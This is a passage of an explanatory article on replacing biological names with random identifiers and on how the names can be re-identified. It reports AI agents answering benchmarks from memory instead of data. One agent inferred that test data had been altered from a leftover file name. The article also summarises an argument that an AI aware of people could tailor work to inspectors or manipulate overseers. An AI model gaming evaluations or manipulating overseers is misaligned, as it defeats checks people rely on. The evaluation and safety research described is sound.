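# Replacing Biological Names with Opaque Identifiers, and Recovering Them from Relational Structure

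## What biological names carry, and why anyone would remove them

Renaming a biological dataset means replacing every gene, protein and organism name in it with a pseudonym, an identifier meant to reveal nothing about the thing it stands for. The measurements stay the same, as do the relations, such as which protein binds which, which gene is active in which tissue, and which organisms occur together. Researchers rename data to find out whether a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) answers from the data it is given or from what it learned in training. Another motive, from work on AI safety, is to train a model on biology while teaching it as little as possible about people. Both uses depend on how much information a name carries and how much of that information remains in the data after the name is removed.

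### Genes, proteins and their identifiers

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring. Some genes serve as instructions for making proteins, and MedlinePlus' *What is a gene?*, from the US National Library of Medicine, puts the number of these genes in humans at about 19,900. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each protein is a long chain of smaller units called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and their order determines the protein's shape and function, as Genetics Home Reference's *How Genes Work* explains.

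Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, so a liver cell differs from a nerve cell largely in which genes it uses and how heavily. Biologists call this use of genes expression. According to the Genomics Education Programme of England's health service, the promoter, a sequence in front of each gene, controls expression through contact with other molecules. Expression data usually come as a table, with genes along one side, tissues or single cells along the other, and a count in each box.

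Proteins also bind, cut and activate one another. An interaction graph represents each gene or protein as a node and each recorded interaction as an edge. Public databases collect these interactions. *What Have Data Standards Ever Done for Us?* describes how UniProt, a large public catalogue of proteins, adds filtered records from these databases to its entries.

Databases need labels that stay the same when names change, so they use accession numbers, which are stable public identifiers for genes, proteins, sequences or organisms. OpenWetWare's *GenBank Accession Numbers* gives U12345 as a typical pattern for a DNA sequence, and the number does not change even when the submitter revises the record. UniProt uses two kinds of label. According to notes hosted by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), the human protein p53 has a readable label, P53_HUMAN, which can change as knowledge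 grows, and a cryptic but stable one, P04637.

### What a name can carry

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) names human genes. Its database held over 42,000 approved symbols when *Genenames.org* (Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues, 2020) described it. Each gene has a short symbol, a longer name and a number. BRAF, for instance, is also HGNC:1097. The committee asks that a name "convey something about the character or function of the gene product", and it prefers to base the names of protein-coding genes on a key normal function (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*).

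A gene's symbol often shows which family it belongs to. Where it can, HGNC gives related genes a common root, based on similar sequence, shared function or membership of the same protein complex. KLF1, KLF2 and KLF3, for example, share the root KLF. It originally stood for "Krüppel-like factor", after a fruit-fly gene whose name is German for "cripple".

Gene names can also refer to diseases. CFTR stands for "cystic fibrosis transmembrane conductance regulator", and according to MedlinePlus, the gene is named after the disease its variants can cause. HGNC now tries to avoid such names, with mixed results, because it also wants to keep symbols stable for clinicians and patients. TSC1, for example, used to stand for "tuberous sclerosis 1" and now stands for "TSC complex subunit 1", which still contains the disease's initials. Names can also be wrong. HGNC first placed OTX3 in the wrong gene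 family and later renamed it DMBX1, so the original symbol was a poor guide to the gene's function.

Even a name given before a gene's function is known can contain information. C3orf18 is the placeholder for a gene of unknown function on chromosome 3. Symbols that begin with KIAA identify genes found by a project at the Kazusa DNA Research Institute. UNC45A is named after the worm gene unc-45, in which "unc" stood for "uncoordinated". Some symbols have changed for reasons unrelated to biology. Bruford and colleagues report that MARCH1 became MARCHF1 because Microsoft Excel kept converting the old symbol into a date.

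Fly geneticists have had more freedom in naming genes. Under FlyBase's *Nomenclature*, the naming rules of the main fruit-fly database, the first peer-reviewed publication normally fixes a gene's name, which should allude to the gene's function, a mutant's appearance or some other relevant feature. A lowercase first letter normally means that the gene was first named for a recessive mutant, whose effect appears only when both copies of the gene carry the mutation. An uppercase first letter points to a dominant mutant or a name based on molecular function. A renaming script that changed the letters but kept their case would preserve this information.

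The same freedom produced joke names. Flies with the *cheap date* mutation are extremely susceptible to alcohol, and the biology blog BiteSize Bio also lists *hamlet*, *kryptonite* and *mothers against drosophila* as odd names. *Sonic hedgehog*, the vertebrate relative of a fly gene called *hedgehog*, is named after a video-game character, and doctors generally shorten the name to SHH. A fly researcher started FlyNome, an online collection of stories about such names, out of frustration that no single source existed, according to Drosophila Information Service's *Announcing FlyNome*.

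Not everything a name carries is harmless. In 2022 the fly community's advisory board set up a committee on offensive gene names, and nearly everything it flagged concerned ethnicity or disability. FlyBoard (2024) recommended renaming *dunce* to *Phosphodiesterase 4*, after its human counterpart, and reducing *midget* to its symbol, *mgt*. It also wanted the symbols of commonly used *dunce* variants to keep part of the old name as a memory aid, so dnc[1] would become Pde4[dnc-1]. Organism names carry the same mixture of associations. The chimpanzee's name, *Pan troglodytes*, combines a Greek god with a cave-dweller, while the public taxonomy database identifies the species by the number 9598.

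### Three carriers of information

Only part of a name's usefulness comes from the string itself. For example, PECAM1 is short for "platelet and endothelial cell adhesion molecule 1". Endothelial cells line the blood vessels, so a reader who had never met the gene could work out from the full name where to look for it.

A gene's symbol also links to what people have written about the gene in papers, textbooks and database entries. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* describes Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of UniProt, as joining protein sequences to "rich manual annotation" and standardised names. The symbol works here as an index term. It need not resemble anything, as long as the text is stored under it, on a server or in a model trained on that text.

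The remaining source of information about a gene is its place in the data, which doesn't depend on its name. In an expression table, PECAM1 has high counts in one group of cells and low counts in most others. In an interaction graph, it has certain neighbours.

*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 540,000 questions about human genes, uses a similar division. It separates questions on full names and synonyms, where cues in the wording may give the answers away, from questions on what a gene does, where a model must have learned the answer. It also reports that genes whose symbols start with LOC typically have very few associated papers, while other genes have substantially more. Renaming an LOC gene therefore removes almost no information, because its symbol is barely informative and little has been written about it, whereas renaming a famous disease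 gene removes a great deal.

Replacing a gene's name with a pseudonym such as "X7Q2" removes any information in the original string and cuts the link to the literature, since nobody can look up the pseudonym. It doesn't change the gene's place in the data, provided that the same pseudonym stands for the same gene wherever the relation between two records matters. For example, if a gene's counts peak in vessel-lining cells, they still peak there after the gene is renamed.

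Some pseudonyms hide the original name better than others. *Proteome-wide copy-number estimation from transcriptomics* includes a table that matches up to ten identifiers for each of 19,062 human genes, so anyone can use it to recover gene symbols that a dataset has replaced with accession numbers. A model may also have memorised the accession numbers. A random token, meaning a pseudonym drawn at random, has no public table linking it to the original name.

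### Two reasons to rename

One argument for renaming as a test is that AI agents (language models that can write and run code) can score well on some scientific benchmarks without using the data. These benchmarks give an agent a question and a dataset, and score its final answer. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset and asked an agent which gene in it identifies endothelial cells. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing, but still gave it as "the only option left" and received full marks. On 18 questions of this kind, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it.

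A correct answer under real names is therefore weak evidence that an agent analyzed the data. Renaming removes the remembered association but keeps the evidence in the table. Zhang and Li renamed the genes in ten questions, using the same opaque identifier for each gene in the data, the question, the answer options and the background text. The agents then became much more likely to follow the data when it had been altered. An agent can still reach an answer by ruling out the alternatives, which seems to be part of what happened with PECAM1.

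The other purpose comes from an argument about AI in general. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) recommend more work on powerful AI systems that do not use human models. By "human models" they mean whatever a system learns about human preferences, approval or thinking.

Their main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably when the AI knows little about people. If an AI that knows about transport but little about people designs a transit network, and the design looks good to inspectors, it probably is good. If the AI has also learned what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the inspectors' approval, so their inspection is no longer an independent check. They compare this to a student who studies past papers instead of the subject, whose marks become weaker evidence of knowing the subject as they rise.

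They also worry about bugs. A system with a flipped sign in its objective does less harm if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns human welfare, and a system that goes wrong can manipulate its overseers more easily if it understands human psychology well. They give less weight to the concerns that a detailed enough model of a person might itself deserve moral consideration and that it might behave as an agent in its own right.

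Kumar and Garrabrant do not treat any of this as decisive, and they acknowledge several difficulties. It is unclear how to use a system that knows nothing about people well, or how to specify a task for it. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Keeping a system ignorant of people also makes oversight harder, because people who supervise its reasoning will teach it about themselves.

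They say that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. They do not discuss biology, so applying their argument to renamed gene data extends it. Measurements of cells seem closer to the virtual world in this respect, and names such as *dunce* or *cheap date* are an obvious way for information about people to enter the data. It is unclear how much renaming would help. A gene symbol reveals little about people compared with the sentences around it, and renaming cannot hide the human concerns reflected in the choice of which genes to study.

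### Re-identification and role recovery

Recovering an entity's name is different from recovering its function. Re-identification means finding the original name behind a pseudonym, as in "X7Q2 is PECAM1". Role recovery means learning what a renamed entity does without learning its name, for example, that X7Q2 is highly active in one group of cells, rises and falls with a dozen other genes, and is a good marker for the group. If the cell types kept their labels, the recovered role can be described in plain words. If they also have pseudonyms, the role is equally valid but much harder for a person to interpret.

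Re-identification needs a named reference, which is any dataset, text or model memory in which names are still attached to relations or measurements. To see why, split the original dataset in two. Let S be its structure, all the measurements and relations with the labels blanked out, and let L be the list that says which name belongs in which blank. Renaming with random tokens discards L and fills the blanks by a draw that is independent of it. The renamed dataset D is then a product of S and chance, so that

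I(L; D | S) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In words, once the structure is known, the renamed data reveal nothing further about the names. A model trained on D alone, from scratch, has no names to give back, however well it learns. This assumes that the renaming caught every trace of the names, which is hard to manage in practice.

A named reference makes it possible to recover the names. A public interaction graph with named nodes describes much the same biology as S, so the two will resemble each other, and a patient reader can line them up and copy the names across. The equation still holds, because the names come from the reference and S shows only where they go.

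A model's memory can serve as the reference too. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models mention by name, and its public data replace 26 of them with opaque pseudonyms. According to its data statement, anyone who re-runs a public prompt may get some of the names back from the model. The median rate was only 5% per call, but calls are easy to repeat. Something similar can happen with genes. In one of the ten renamed tasks that Zhang and Li ran, the models still identified the study that the data came from.

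Role recovery is desirable for both purposes. A test with hidden names is meant to show whether a model can work out from the data what a gene does, and a scientific model that could not learn the roles of its renamed genes would be useless. Re-identification, which matches the identifiers back to the real names, undermines both purposes, but who can attempt it differs between them. A model under test has usually been trained on the literature, so it already has a named reference to compare the data with. A model trained only on renamed data has no such reference, but the people working with it do, and so does any other model that was trained on the literature and is given the data.

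## Choosing the replacement identifiers

The easiest way to rename a dataset is to delete the gene symbols and keep the accession numbers, which most biological files already contain. But public tables map these numbers back to gene symbols, and software can automate the lookup, so the data only looks anonymous to a person. *Empowering biologists to decode omics data* presents Genekitr, a public tool that converts between gene symbols and UniProt, Entrez and Ensembl identifiers. When Zhang and Li hid the gene symbols in their test files, they also dropped the Ensembl number columns for this reason.

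### What accession numbers give away

Many database identifiers have parts that a reader can interpret without a lookup table. The systematic names of baker's yeast genes are a clear example. In YAL001C, Y stands for yeast, A for the first chromosome, L for its left arm, and 001 for the first gene out from the centromere, the narrow point of the chromosome. The final C shows which of the two DNA strands carries the gene. A yeast dataset that keeps these names therefore reveals where each gene lies in the genome relative to the others.

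Locus tags, the labels that genome projects give to genes, do much the same for many bacteria and plants. They usually follow the order of the genes on the chromosome. AT1G01010 is a gene (G) near one end of chromosome 1 in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small cress. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the genes b0342, b0343 and b0344 are neighbours. Bacteria often have genes for one job side by side, and these three are *lacA*, *lacY* and *lacZ*, which the cell switches on together to use lactose. Someone who recognised one of them could guess the other two from the numbers.

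In RefSeq, a US government collection of reference sequences, an identifier's prefix gives the type of molecule. NM_ marks a messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which the cell makes a protein. NP_ marks a protein, and NR_ marks an RNA that does not code for one. For example, NM_000546 is a messenger RNA of the gene TP53. UniProt's readable labels, such as P53_HUMAN, combine a mnemonic for the protein with a code for the species.

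Even serial numbers can leak information about the names they replace. HGNC numbered many of its older genes in alphabetical order, so BRAF is HGNC:1097, BRCA1 is HGNC:1100 and BRCA2 is HGNC:1101. Pseudonyms numbered in the order of an alphabetical gene list leak the same information.

### How much of the table models remember

A language model tested without web access has no conversion table, so it must rely on whatever part of one it has memorised. Most of the models that researchers have measured have memorised very little.

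GeneTuring, a benchmark of 1,600 genomics questions, includes 100 that ask for the gene symbol for an Ensembl identifier. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (2025), Shang, Liao and colleagues put each question to most of their models three times. On the Ensembl questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time without web browsing and right 99% of the time with it. Search helps less with obscure entities. *MetaBench* (2025) tested models on matching the identifiers of metabolites, small molecules involved in a cell's chemistry, between databases. No model got more than 0.87% right without search, and the five that could search got 20% to 41% right.

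Saadi and Wang (2026) report more recent figures for proteins in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*. They gave five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) the UniProt accession numbers of human proteins and asked for the gene symbols. They tested one model on 16,388 proteins and the others on 1,000 each, and all five scored 0.0%. They also asked where in the cell each protein is found. The best model was right 23.9% of the time, which is lower than the score for answering "cytoplasm" every time.

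When Saadi and Wang put the correct gene symbol next to the accession number, four of the five models did about as well as with the symbol alone. When the symbol was wrong, the same four models identified the protein by that wrong symbol in 85% to 99% of cases. An accession number is close to opaque for models like these, but leaving one gene symbol in the text is enough to reveal what the renaming was meant to hide.

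Memorising a mapping may not be enough to benefit from it either. In the main experiment, on drugs, one model could correctly name 62 molecules from a text code for their structure. It knew what 40.3% of those molecules treat when given their names, but only 3.2% when given just the codes. This gap offers limited protection because, although the protein prompts told models not to explain their answers, a model that reasons at length could write down the name first and then use everything it knows about it.

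Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, tested how easily a model learns such mappings. They used three vocabularies: the Gene Ontology (GO) terms for locations in the cell, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which lists signs and symptoms of disease, and pairs of protein names and gene symbols. GO and HPO use arbitrary numbers, such as HP:0001337 for "tremor". For each vocabulary, they drew 200 pairs, balanced between common and rare identifiers, and wrote each pair as five differently worded questions. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, separately on each vocabulary and in each direction, and tested it on both the training pairs and the remaining pairs.

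The first three numeric columns below show percentage accuracy before this extra training. The others show the share of pairs on which Llama 8B changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Mapping | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o | Training pairs gained | Unseen pairs gained | Unseen pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO number → term | 0.5 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 33.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| GO term → number | 2.4 | 17.5 | 35.6 | 77.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
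| HPO number → term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HPO term → number | 0.4 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gene symbol → protein | 22.8 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Protein → gene symbol | 73.7 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

The rows that start from an identifier matter most for re-identification, and they are also the harder ones. Learning 200 GO numbers did not help with the rest, because the numbers are arbitrary and one cannot be inferred from another. Only learning gene symbols helped with unseen pairs, and the 13.9% gain there falls to 7.9 points after subtracting the losses.

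Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of gene symbols. They compared embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, and found that a gene symbol's embedding was closer to that of its own protein name than to those of other proteins (an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.48). GO and HPO identifiers showed no such difference. The "unseen" pairs were absent from the extra training, but many were probably in the model's earlier training data, so some of the gain may be old knowledge that the extra training made easier to retrieve.

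Models mostly remember the identifiers of well-known entries. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the numbers of all 42,854 GO terms, and it got 12.7% right. They then sorted the terms into 50 groups by how often a term and its number appear together on the web. Accuracy rose with this frequency across the groups, with a rank correlation of 0.98. If the same is true of gene accession numbers, they hide obscure genes well but famous ones badly, and a test of whether a model relies on fame mainly needs to hide the famous ones.

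Recall also rose with model size in nearly every row of the table, so the frontier models of 2026 may have considerably higher recall than GPT-4o did. Accession numbers hide names tolerably well from a small model without web access, but an agent that can search or run conversion software can recover the names.

### The form of a random token

A random identifier can either show or hide the type of entity it replaces. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026), which describes a method for checking whether a model relies on data or memory, uses codes that show the type, such as Gene_088. The prefix adds nothing in a table column already headed "gene", but it can resolve ambiguity in running text. For example, "K4VZ9Q inhibits R7HD2N" could describe a drug acting on a protein or one protein acting on another, and prefixes would show which. Prefixes are useful if the task takes types for granted,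 but they leak information if the model is supposed to work out the types. For a training set that should contain as little human language as possible, an arbitrary letter for each type can replace the English word.

Another choice is between numbered placeholders and random strings. The best comparison comes from *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026), which gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic notation and asked for the state of each game after five moves. It ran the task with the original names, numbered placeholders (term1, term2), unrelated dictionary words, and random strings of five to eight letters and digits, without changing the logic of the rules.

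Random strings led to more overlap between the predicted and true states than numbered placeholders did for all four models. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average overlap was 0.90 with random strings, 0.82 with placeholders and 0.87 with the original names. Results were mixed on a stricter measure, the share of states predicted perfectly. Random strings did better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (64% against 58%) and Llama 3.3 70B, while placeholders did very slightly better for the other two. On this measure, every model did best with the original names and worst with dictionary words, perhaps because a word like "chair" has misleading associations.

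So form alone can change the score, though no single form scored best everywhere, and the effects may differ in size on gene tables. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that models confuse term1 and term2 because they look so alike. That is plausible, because a tokenizer first splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Gene_088 might become "Gene", "_" and "088", in which case thousands of pseudonyms share their first two pieces. Some tokenizers keep up to three digits together and others separate every digit, so Gene_1088 can begin with the same pieces as Gene_108. Padding the numbers to the same length at least stops one pseudonym from being the beginning of another.

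Random strings are easier to tell apart, but they usually take more tokens per mention, which adds up in a table of 20,000 genes. They can also contain real gene symbols by chance. Suppose 20,000 pseudonyms each have seven characters, drawn at random from 26 letters and 10 digits. Each pseudonym contains five three-character runs, which makes 100,000 runs in total, and there are 36³ = 46,656 possible runs. A given three-letter gene symbol, such as MYC, will therefore appear about twice on average across the whole set. It is easy to check the pseudonyms against a list of real symbols and discard the matches.

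The form of the replacement tokens also makes tests with hidden names harder to interpret. In *GenoMorph* (2026), a text-only version of the Qwen3 model scored 39.66 percentage points lower on questions about genetic disease when anonymous identifiers replaced the names of genes and other molecules. Most of that drop may well have occurred because the model could no longer use what it knew about the named molecules, but some could come from the awkwardness of the identifiers. Running the same test with two forms of identifier would help estimate how much.

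### Keeping or destroying the mapping

Random tokens create a new secret, the table that links them to names. Cuccarese's software saves this table to a file, and a second script uses it to restore the real names in the model's answer, since a laboratory cannot act on advice to study Gene_088. If the model under test is an agent that can open files, it could read the table, so the file should be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

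Destroying the table removes that danger, but then nobody can trace an error back to a gene or add next year's data under the same pseudonyms. Destroying it also gives no protection if someone can rebuild it. The protocol in *Epistemic Blinding* shuffles the names with a fixed seed, a number that makes a computer's shuffle repeatable, so anyone with the code, the seed and the list of names can reproduce the mapping. This is useful for an audit that others should be able to repeat, but if a dataset is supposed to stay anonymous, the seed has to be kept as secret as the table.

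An attacker can easily recover gene symbols from their ordinary hashes. A hash function turns a string into a fixed scramble of characters that nobody can practically run backwards, so it can produce pseudonyms without a lookup table. But the approved gene symbols are a short public list, so an attacker can hash them all in moments and compare the results. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret value into each calculation, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

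Releasing a benchmark together with its mapping can gradually make the identifiers recognizable. Later models may train on both and learn what each random token stands for, as they can with accession numbers. Generating a new mapping for each test run avoids this problem.

### One pseudonym everywhere, or a new one each time

The remaining choice is how widely a pseudonym should keep the same meaning. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) turned news articles into a reading test. Hermann and colleagues wanted a program to answer from the article and not from general knowledge, so they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with markers such as @entity5. They reshuffled the markers each time the program loaded an article, so that it could not learn anything lasting about any marker.

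*BIOMRC* (2020), a reading test built from biomedical texts, comes in both versions. Setting A uses global renaming, which gives each entity one pseudonym across the whole dataset. A system can then learn from many passages that a certain pseudonym stands for a drug, or that certain words tend to appear near it, and may guess an answer without reading the passage. Setting B uses per-document renaming and restarts the numbering from @entity0 in every item, so the system has only the passage to go on, as a non-expert would. If the numbers follow the order of mention, @entity0 is always the first entity mentioned, which can give a small hint unless the numbers are reshuffled.

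Three short records about two proteins show the difference. TP53 helps stop damaged cells from dividing, and MDM2 inhibits TP53.

| Original | Accession numbers | Global renaming | Per-document renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDM2 binds TP53 and marks it for destruction. | Q00987 binds P04637 and marks it for destruction. | R7HD2N binds K4VZ9Q and marks it for destruction. | T8QM5B binds J2XC6L and marks it for destruction. |
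| DNA damage raises the level of TP53. | DNA damage raises the level of P04637. | DNA damage raises the level of K4VZ9Q. | DNA damage raises the level of W5GN3F. |
| Some sarcomas contain too much MDM2. | Some sarcomas contain too much Q00987. | Some sarcomas contain too much R7HD2N. | Some sarcomas contain too much H6ZP4V. |

With accession numbers, a reader can look up both proteins and connect the records to everything else published about them. Global renaming blocks the lookup but keeps the connections between the records. A reader can still work out that one protein builds up after DNA damage, that a second protein normally destroys it, and that some tumours have too much of the second, even though no single record contains all three facts. This is a good example of role recovery, and a cancer biologist would probably go further and name both proteins.

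Under per-document renaming, the two proteins have four pseudonyms. The first record still shows that one protein acts on another, but nothing links either of them to the protein whose level DNA damage raises or to the one in the sarcomas. Each record keeps the rest of its content, so an expert might still identify both proteins from the first sentence alone.

Per-document renaming can destroy an interaction graph. If each interaction is a separate record, a protein with 50 partners becomes 50 unrelated proteins with one partner each, leaving no graph for a model to learn from or for an attacker to match with a named one.

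Global renaming is difficult in practice because the software has to know which strings refer to the same entity. Genekitr notes that PD1, a common name for one human gene, matches three official symbols (PDCD1, SNCA and SPATA2). The software can give two genes the same pseudonym if it matches a name wrongly, or give one gene two pseudonyms if it misses a synonym.

A pseudonym should stay consistent across the records that the task needs to relate, and only those. Zhang and Li needed consistent pseudonyms within each task, but separate tasks of that kind could use different mappings. Cuccarese keeps one code per gene across several datasets because his system combines evidence from all of them. A training set usually needs a single mapping throughout, because a model can learn what a protein does only from records it can connect.

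## Removing the other traces of a name from a dataset

A gene's name usually appears in several places in a dataset. It labels a row of the expression table, and it may also be in cell type labels, saved results from an earlier analysis and the text that describes the study. Under global renaming, a single copy of the name left beside its pseudonym can identify the gene throughout the collection.

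Zhang and Li's ten renamed tasks are a well-documented example of how to find these copies. Their data came as h5ad files, a common format for single-cell measurements. These files can hold a main table of counts, a raw copy, other versions called layers, descriptions of the genes and cells, and results of earlier analyses.

### Listing the entities and all their names

The first step is to decide which types of entity to rename. Genes and proteins should be renamed together because they often share a name. The names of drugs, diseases, cell lines and genetically altered mouse strains can also reveal which gene or protein an identifier replaced. For example, the drug trastuzumab is known for binding the protein HER2, so "trastuzumab binds K7TQ2M" identifies K7TQ2M to anyone who knows the drug.

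The next step is to collect every name each entity has had. *Thesaurus-based disambiguation of gene symbols* (2005) merged five databases and found 63,148 symbols for 26,367 human genes, or about 2.4 each. Old symbols stay in the literature after the official ones change. *Genenames.org: the HGNC and PGNC resources in 2026* (Seal, Braschi and colleagues, 2025) reports that BVES is now POPDC1 and C20orf27 is now ADISSP, so a renaming script must include all four symbols. HGNC's website has a tool that checks a list of strings against all approved, previous, withdrawn and alternative symbols. *HGNChelper* (Oh, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2022) describes software that finds and corrects invalid human and mouse gene symbols.

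Organism names change too. Patel, Lain and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial named entity recognition and normalisation for AI-assisted literature review and meta-analysis*, ran their software on 6,927 articles about the microbes in and on the human body. For one phylum of bacteria, 132 articles used the name *Spirochaetes*, and only one used the name the taxonomy database currently accepts.

Lists of former gene names can also include the names of inherited conditions. HGNC used to name these conditions as well as genes, and when researchers found the gene responsible for one, HGNC merged the two entries. *Comment on Herring et al*, a reply from HGNC, explains that the entry for the gene RAB39B absorbed "Waisman syndrome" in this way. A script that used the list unedited would replace the disease's name with the gene's pseudonym.

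The list of names should also include accession numbers. *The importance of being the HGNC* describes how the committee's page for each gene links to the gene's entries in Ensembl, NCBI Gene, GenBank, UniProt and other databases. One database may not supply all of these numbers. *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)* (2025) reports that, among genes with easily confused symbols, Ensembl lacked NCBI numbers for 359 rat genes, nine mouse genes and one human gene, although most of these genes did have NCBI numbers.

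A single mapping then links all of an entity's names to one pseudonym. Internally, the mapping should identify genes by a stable number, because symbols can be ambiguous. In the 2005 thesaurus, 4.9% of symbols stood for more than one gene, and 17.5% of genes had at least one such symbol. Bacterial gene names can also be ambiguous, and *Curation of the AMRFinderPlus databases* reports that researchers gave the same name to different genes for resistance to the antibiotic colistin. Ambiguous symbols need a separate list, since only the context shows which pseudonym is right.

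### Applying the mapping

Zhang and Li replaced each gene symbol with an identifier such as G21386 in both the main table and the raw copy of every file. This also relabeled the layers, which share the main table's gene labels. Zhang and Li also dropped every other column that described the genes, including the biotype (the kind of gene), because a biotype can narrow down which gene an identifier stands for. Of the 44,476 human genes in HGNC's database in September 2025, Seal and colleagues count only 568 for small nucleolar RNAs, so that label alone rules out nearly 99% of the candidates.

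The same mapping has to cover the questions, answer options, background text and cell labels. Biologists often name cells after a marker gene, as in "CD14+ monocytes", so Zhang and Li replaced the gene name in such labels. *ENQUIRE automatically reconstructs, expands, and drives enrichment analysis* (2025) describes a literature-mining tool that can ignore gene names inside labels such as "CD8+ lymphocytes", so using it for renaming would leave those names in place. Even a rewritten label gives a hint, because it still contains the word "monocytes" and CD14 is a well-known marker of those cells.

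Some symbols had to stay because they had another meaning in the study. CTRL is a gene, but it is also short for "control", and RPE is both a gene and a layer of cells in the eye. Cluster numbers such as C2 can also match gene symbols. In one task, Zhang and Li kept TET2 and DNMT3A in the file, though no longer as row labels, because the experimental groups were named after these two mutated genes.

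A description can also take the place of a name. One question referred to RHO, which makes the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, as "the rod opsin gene". With RHO renamed in the table, nobody could tell which row the question was about, so Zhang and Li left the question out. In a training set, however, such a phrase identifies the gene, and a search for symbols will not find the phrase.

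The order of replacement matters as well. RXFP1-AS1 lies on the opposite DNA strand from RXFP1 and is named after it. If a script replaces RXFP1 first, it produces something like "M3WD8J-AS1", which still shows how the two genes are related. Matching the longest names first, in a single pass, avoids this.

### File headers, saved results and row order

The compression program gzip can store a file's original name and a timestamp in a header that people rarely look at. A stored name such as "TP53_knockout.csv" would reveal a gene. While Zhang and Li were developing their tests, one agent worked out from a stored file name that they had swapped some of the data. They therefore passed every file through one program that stores only the file's current name and sets the timestamp to zero.

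The program also deletes saved results, such as statistics for each gene. A list of the top marker genes for each cell type could still contain the old names, and averages computed before an edit would show the original values. The unedited files went through the same program, because otherwise a missing field could show which files Zhang and Li had changed.

Row order can also reveal names. Many gene tables list genes alphabetically or by chromosomal position, so anyone with a standard gene list in the same order can match the rows to names. The rows must therefore be put in a random order, the same one in every table that shares them. Zhang and Li shuffled the genes and cells in control versions of their tasks and found that answers changed no more often than they did between two runs on the same data.

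The last step is to check that the data still support the same scientific answer. Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic for each task in advance. For a question about marker genes, it was a gene's average expression in the relevant cell type minus its average in all other cells, and the answer was the option with the highest value. They recalculated the statistics on every renamed file, and the same option won in all ten tasks. This check can detect damage, such as two genes sharing a pseudonym. They also confirmed that the names of the option genes no longer appeared in the text, though such a search finds only the names on its list.

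### Fields that identify an entity without its name

A protein's sequence can identify it as reliably as its name. Suppose a renamed dataset includes the amino acid sequence of K4VZ9Q, the pseudonym for TP53 in the earlier example. The name can be recovered as follows:

1. Copy the sequence, which has 393 letters and begins MEEPQSDPSVEPPLSQETFSDLWKLLPENN.
2. Search for it in a public file of human protein sequences. An exact text match is often enough.
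3. If there is no exact match, perhaps because the sequence is incomplete or contains a mutation, use a similarity search such as BLAST. This program finds short stretches that the sequence shares with known proteins and extends them into longer alignments. For each result, it estimates how many equally good matches would occur by chance.
4. Read the header of the best match. In UniProt, it contains P04637, P53_HUMAN and the gene symbol TP53.
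5. Replace K4VZ9Q with TP53 in every record.

Even a short fragment of a protein's sequence can be enough to identify it. Humans have some 20,000 proteins of about 500 amino acids each, so a fragment could start at roughly 10 million positions. There are 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, possible strings of eight amino acids. If amino acids occurred at random, a given string of eight would appear about 0.0004 times on average across all those positions. Related proteins share stretches of sequence, so telling them apart can take a longer fragment.

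Consistently swapping each amino acid letter for another symbol does not help much, because the pattern of repeats survives. MEEPQ, for example, has the pattern 1-2-2-3-4 under any such code. An attacker can convert all public sequences into these patterns and search them in the same way.

A protein's sequence can also reveal its role when its name gives little information. Seal and colleagues report that HGNC renamed the gene KIAA2026 to BRD10 after a deep-learning method from Google DeepMind matched part of its protein to a known building block, the bromodomain.

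Removing sequences prevents these searches, but a model then cannot learn how a protein's sequence determines its shape, predict the effect of an unfamiliar mutation, or recognise from the sequences that two proteins are related. A table of similarity scores between the renamed proteins would preserve some of the lost information. Cuccarese removes more, giving the model only a few summary numbers per gene. One measures how much a gene's nearest neighbours in a protein model's embedding space overlap with the genes significantly mutated in a cancer. Publishing the embeddings themselves would be riskier, because anyone could run the same public model on named proteins and look for matches.

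Genome coordinates are just as easy to look up. TP53 lies near position 7.68 million on chromosome 17 in the current human reference genome, and any genome browser will show the gene at that position. Subtracting a secret number from every position hides the location but preserves gene lengths and the gaps between genes, which an attacker can compare with a public map.

Chemical structures can also reveal a name. In a common text notation, aspirin is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O, which public chemical databases accept as a search term. Systematic chemical names describe the structure, so Cuccarese warns that hiding these names destroys information a model may legitimately need.

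Citations should also be removed, since a reader can use an article number to find the title, which often names the gene. Some measurements can also identify a gene. According to Cuccarese, a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS.

### Finding names in running text

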